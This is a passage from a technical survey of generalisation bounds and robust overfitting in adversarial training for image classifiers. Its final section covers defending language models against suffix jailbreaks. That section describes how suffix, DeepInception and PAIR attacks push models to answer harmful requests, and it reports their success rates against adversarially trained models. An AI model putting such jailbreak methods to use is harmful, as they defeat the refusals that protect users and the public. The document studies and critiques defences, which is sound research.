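Xiao and colleagues conclude that robust test accuracy falls during long training at a speed between order r√T and order rT. The lower rate doesn't follow from their theorem, which gives a lower bound on stability rather than on error. The bound shows that changing a training example moves the weights, but weights can move without affecting predictions. For example, suppose a training algorithm multiplies all of a linear classifier's weights by 1,000 whenever the first training example has label 1. Changing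 that label moves the weights a long way, but the multiplication alone doesn't change any predictions.

The lower bound also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. Xing and colleagues point out that with T = n² steps and a learning rate of n^(−3/2), both the stability bound and the optimisation error are of order 1/√n, which matches the minimax excess risk. They call this choice impractical. For 50,000 images, it requires 2.5 billion steps of one image each, or 50,000 passes through the data, at a learning rate of about one ten-millionth.

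For convex losses, the term without n disappears altogether if the learner finds the exact minimum of a penalised loss. The argument goes back to Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002). Add a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the average adversarial loss, so that the total curves upwards at a rate of at least λ in every direction, with or without kinks. Replacing one example changes the slope of the total by at most 2L/n, so the minimum moves by at most 2L/(λn). The generalisation gap is then at most 2L²/(λn), and the penalty costs at most λD²/2, where D is the length of the best weight vector. With λ = 2L/(D√n), the expected excess risk is at most

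2LD/√n

for any attack radius. The extra term therefore comes from running SGD with practical learning rates on a loss with kinks. It doesn't show that learning against an adversary needs more data.

The loss of a deep network is not convex. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) notes that if the ordinary loss is smooth, the adversarial loss is still weakly convex, so adding a large enough quadratic penalty makes it convex. That penalty may be too large for the network to fit the data well.

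Xing and colleagues instead add a little random noise to the weights and inputs at each step, so that training rarely lands on a kink. They prove that this improves stability for linear regression and two kinds of linear classification with Gaussian inputs.

### Robust overfitting

The stability bounds do suggest why long adversarial training might be harmful. If D now stands for the distance from the initial weights to the best ones, Xiao and colleagues bound the expected excess risk after T steps by

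aLJT + 2aL²T/n + D²/(aT) + aL².

The first two terms grow with T, while the third, which measures how far training still is from the minimum, shrinks. Stopping at T = D/(a√(LJ + 2L²/n)) minimizes the bound, which is then 2D√(LJ + 2L²/n) + aL². With L = K = D = 1 and r = 8/255, the bound is at least 0.5 however large n is.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, had already documented the effect in experiments. Ordinary networks usually keep improving on test data, or at least don't get worse, when training continues long after they fit the training set. In adversarial training, the robust error on the training set keeps falling, but the robust test error reaches a minimum soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then rises. Against attacks that can change every pixel by up to r, they measured these robust test errors:

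| Images | r | Lowest during training | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred kinds) | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet (a thousand kinds) | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The increase also occurs with Euclidean attacks, but it is smaller on the first three data sets, for example 2.7 points on CIFAR-10.

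Rice and colleagues chose the best moment in training using the test set, which biases the lowest error slightly downward, but this can't explain the 8.2-point difference on CIFAR-10. With 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over 200 candidate networks put every measured error within 2.3 points of its true value with 99 per cent confidence.

Stopping adversarial training early reduced robust error as much as several years of better algorithms had. TRADES, which many researchers regarded as a clear advance, had a published robust error of 43.4 per cent on CIFAR-10, and plain adversarial training reached 43.2 per cent when stopped early. The error of TRADES rose to 50.6 per cent when Rice and colleagues let it run to the end. They also tried smoother learning-rate schedules, penalties on the weights, larger networks and several ways of altering the training images,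 but none did significantly better than early stopping. The one partial exception was additional unlabelled data, which gave better networks at some points in an erratic training run.

These results fit poorly with the idealisation of adversarial training as RERM. The network at the end of training is closer to minimising the robust training error than the network halfway through, yet it does worse on new data. Uniform convergence can't explain this, because it gives the same guarantee for both networks.

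Xiao and colleagues tested their explanation by training with a fixed learning rate and perturbation radii of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 (out of 255). Robust test accuracy fell faster for larger radii, as their bound suggests. This is only weak evidence for their explanation, since others also predict that stronger attacks cause more overfitting.

*Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training* instead attributes the problem to how software searches for perturbations. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses only the sign of the gradient for each pixel and moves the pixel by a fixed amount in that direction. If a gradient is close to zero, a tiny change in the network can flip the gradient's sign and move the pixel the other way, so two nearly identical networks may train on quite different images. The paper proves bounds that depend on how strongly an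 attack magnifies small differences, and finds that many similar attacks have the same weakness.

### Accuracy and the number of images

Along with their Gaussian theorem, Schmidt and colleagues tested how robust accuracy depends on n in real networks. They trained convolutional networks on nested, class-balanced random subsets of MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and attacked the networks with 20 steps of PGD. For each subset size and test radius, they kept the best result over all training radii and network sizes.

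On all three data sets, reaching a given robust accuracy took considerably more images than reaching the same ordinary accuracy. The difference was clearest on SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images. There, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

In their model with nearly binary features, rounding the inputs removes the need for extra data. They also tested this prediction on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white. They replaced the network's first layer with fixed thresholds, one of which outputs 0 for a black pixel even after an adversary has brightened it by r. The networks then needed far fewer images to become robust. On CIFAR-10 the thresholds made no significant difference, as expected for colour photographs.

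A lower bound on sample complexity must hold for every learner, so no number of trained networks can establish one. Schmidt and colleagues hoped that taking the best result over many settings would reveal a property of the data rather than of the learner. Their CIFAR-10 network fitted the training set almost perfectly even under attack, but its robust test accuracy was only 47 per cent, the best published value at the time. They suggested that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. Two years later, Rice and colleagues reached 56.8 per cent with the same 50,000 images by stopping training early, so part of the gap was probably due to training for too long rather than to a shortage of data.

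### Millions of synthetic images

More recent networks have reached much higher robust accuracy by training on synthetic images. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces a leaderboard of defences. Its top two entries, both from 2023, have robust accuracies of 71.07 and 70.69 per cent on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. Each network trained on an additional 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times the size of the original training set.

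The leaderboard lists both as using no extra data because the image generator learned from the CIFAR-10 training images. A procedure that trains a generator on n images and then trains a classifier on the generator's output is still a learner with n examples, so every lower bound for n examples applies to it. The rise from 47 to 71 per cent therefore required better learners and more computation, but no more real data.

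In 2024 Bartoldson and co-authors raised the figure to about 74 per cent and fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict robust accuracy from the size of the network and the amount of training data. The laws predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90 per cent. They estimate that human accuracy would also level off near 90 per cent, because some attacks change an image so much that it no longer shows its original class. If so, the remaining 10 per cent shortfall comes from scoring predictions against the original label.

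The rate of improvement is hard to compare with the theory. The 71 per cent network was trained on a thousand times as many images as Rice and colleagues' early-stopped network, and its robust error was 28.9 per cent, down from 43.2. If the error falls towards zero as a power of the number of images, the exponent is 0.06. If it falls towards a floor of 10 per cent, the exponent for the error above the floor is 0.08, and with a floor of 25 per cent it is 0.22. Two points can't determine both a floor and an exponent. The networks and attacks also differed, and the synthetic images are not independent draws from the true distribution.

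The theory would be compatible with any of these values. Excess risk falls like n^(−1/2) in the agnostic setting and like 1/n for Gaussian data. For general smooth functions of 3,072 pixel values, with β = α = 1, the ordinary term falls like n^(−0.0007). A measured exponent of 0.08 is far from all three, but none of these rates is a prediction for photographs.

### Do any of the bounds give a useful number?

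The general bounds give no useful numerical guarantee for networks of these sizes. The networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 have about 11 million weights. If each weight is a 32-bit number, the bound for finite classes limits the gap between training and true robust error to 49, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 12 billion images.

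The stability bound is also loose. With L = K = 1, r = 8/255 and a learning rate of 0.01, the term aLJT reaches 1 after about 1,600 steps, or four passes through CIFAR-10 at 128 images per step. Robust overfitting typically starts after about a hundred passes. Deep networks are likely to have much larger values of L and K, which would make the term reach 1 even sooner.

Better constants alone would not fix distribution-free bounds. Networks of this kind can fit random labels on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which suggests that their VC dimension is at least 50,000. If so, the usual lower-bound argument, with 50,000 equally likely points and a coin toss for each label, shows that no learner with 50,000 examples can guarantee an expected error below about 18 per cent, even without an adversary. A useful bound must therefore take into account some property of images that makes them easier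 to learn than this worst case. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) takes a step in that direction by replacing uniform stability, which ignores the data distribution, with a notion of stability that depends on it.

A separate test set does give a useful estimate of the error against a fixed attack. With 10,000 test images, a finished network's measured error is within 1.6 percentage points of its true value with 99 per cent confidence, regardless of the number of weights. However, a better attack may find perturbations that the first one missed. Rice and colleagues list several defences that seemed to work until someone attacked them more cleverly. An upper bound on the robust error itself requires a proof for each test image that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. Methods for finding such proofs exist, but they don't always scale to large networks.

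### Voting networks

The 2026 results suggest an experiment in which many networks are trained on random halves of the data and then vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri call better forms of adversarial training a particularly compelling direction for future work, because their learner uses RERM only as a black box. They also suggest that a vote may act like a single network with more parameters.

The proof requires each voter to have no robust errors on its own half of the data. Large networks come close to this on CIFAR-10. But when d is at least as large as n, the error bound of 60d/n exceeds 1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that voting would help. Each voter also trains on only half the data, so it is probably worse on its own than a network trained on all of it.

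Voting among networks helps if the adversary can't find one perturbation that fools half of them. In Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, a single shift defeats every classifier trained on too few examples, so voting can't help. If attacks transfer as easily between image networks, voting will help only a little.

A fair test would compare a vote of fully trained networks with a single network stopped early, because early stopping already removes much of the overfitting that the vote is meant to correct. The attack would have to target the whole vote, since a perturbation designed for one network may fail against the others and make the vote look more robust than it is.

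Averaging a network's weights from different points in training is related to voting but takes less compute. Xiao and colleagues prove that averaging halves their bound on the generalisation gap for convex losses. But averaging produces a single network, so the argument for majority votes doesn't apply.

### Language models

Language models face a different kind of attack, the suffix jailbreak, in which the attacker appends a string of seemingly meaningless tokens (words or parts of words) to a harmful request, chosen to make the model answer instead of refusing. Adversarial training searches for such suffixes and trains the model to refuse anyway. Including ordinary requests in the training data keeps the model useful. Longer suffixes make stronger attacks, but searching for them takes more memory and time.

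Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that a model can withstand suffixes of length M after training on suffixes whose length is only of order √M. Their proof concerns a much simpler model, a single attention layer without the usual non-linear step. Its prompt contains N examples (x, y) of a linear rule with p features, followed by a new input, and the model has to predict the new label. The adversary appends further examples and can move each of their inputs by a distance of up to r. Let m be the number of appended examples in training and M the number at test time. For r of order √p, their bound on the adversarial error is of order

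p + p²/N + N²M²/m⁴.

The last term stays the same if m grows like √M, which is the basis for their claim. The bound is not a sample-complexity bound, because the analysis assumes training on the exact average over all possible tasks, so the number of training prompts does not appear.

It also doesn't show that training with m = √M makes the model robust. Suppose the features are independent with variance 1, p = 10, N = M = 100 and r = √10, and measure error as half the average squared error. The formulas of Fu and colleagues then give:

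| Model | Bound on the adversarial error |
|---|---|
| Trained with m = 10 | 160 |
| Trained with m = 100 | 21 |
| Always predicts 0 | 5 (exact error) |

The bound is always at least 2p, four times the error of predicting 0. For m = 10 the true error is also large, because the adversary can cause an error of at least about 21 by moving each appended input along the direction of the new input.

In this case, the trained model estimates the linear rule by averaging yx over the prompt, then multiplies the resulting prediction by a constant, which is 0.52 for m = 10 and 0.04 for m = 100. Training on longer suffixes thus protects the model by pushing its predictions close to zero, much as adversarial training shrinks the weights in linear regression.

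Fu and colleagues' main theorems don't include a lower bound. A lower bound containing the term N²M²/m⁴ could hold only for this training method, not for all models, because the model that always predicts 0 has an error of p/2 whatever m and M are.

The experiments on real language models are more encouraging. Fu and colleagues trained five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens. They then attacked the models with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens on 100 harmful requests. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of all suffix attacks by at least 30 per cent, even at 120 tokens. This training took 12 to 14 hours, while training on 50-token suffixes took 18 to 20.

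When the same search method produced the suffixes for training and testing, the success rate correlated strongly with √M/m (above 0.7 for every model). Any quantity that rises with M and falls with m would correlate with the success rate, so this doesn't confirm the square root. A sharper test would use the same data to compare the pairs m = 5 and M = 5, m = 10 and M = 20, and m = 20 and M = 80. All three have the same √M/m, so the attacks should succeed about equally often in each if the square root is right.

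For four other methods of finding suffixes, the correlation was often weak or absent, in two cases because the trained models blocked nearly every attack. Fu and colleagues also tried two attacks that don't use suffixes. Against DeepInception, which hides the request in a fictional scene, training with 20 tokens reduced the success rate to zero in both models they tested. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request. Its success rate against Vicuna, one of the five models, fell from 84 to 42 per cent after training with 20 tokens, but was 55 per cent after training with 50.
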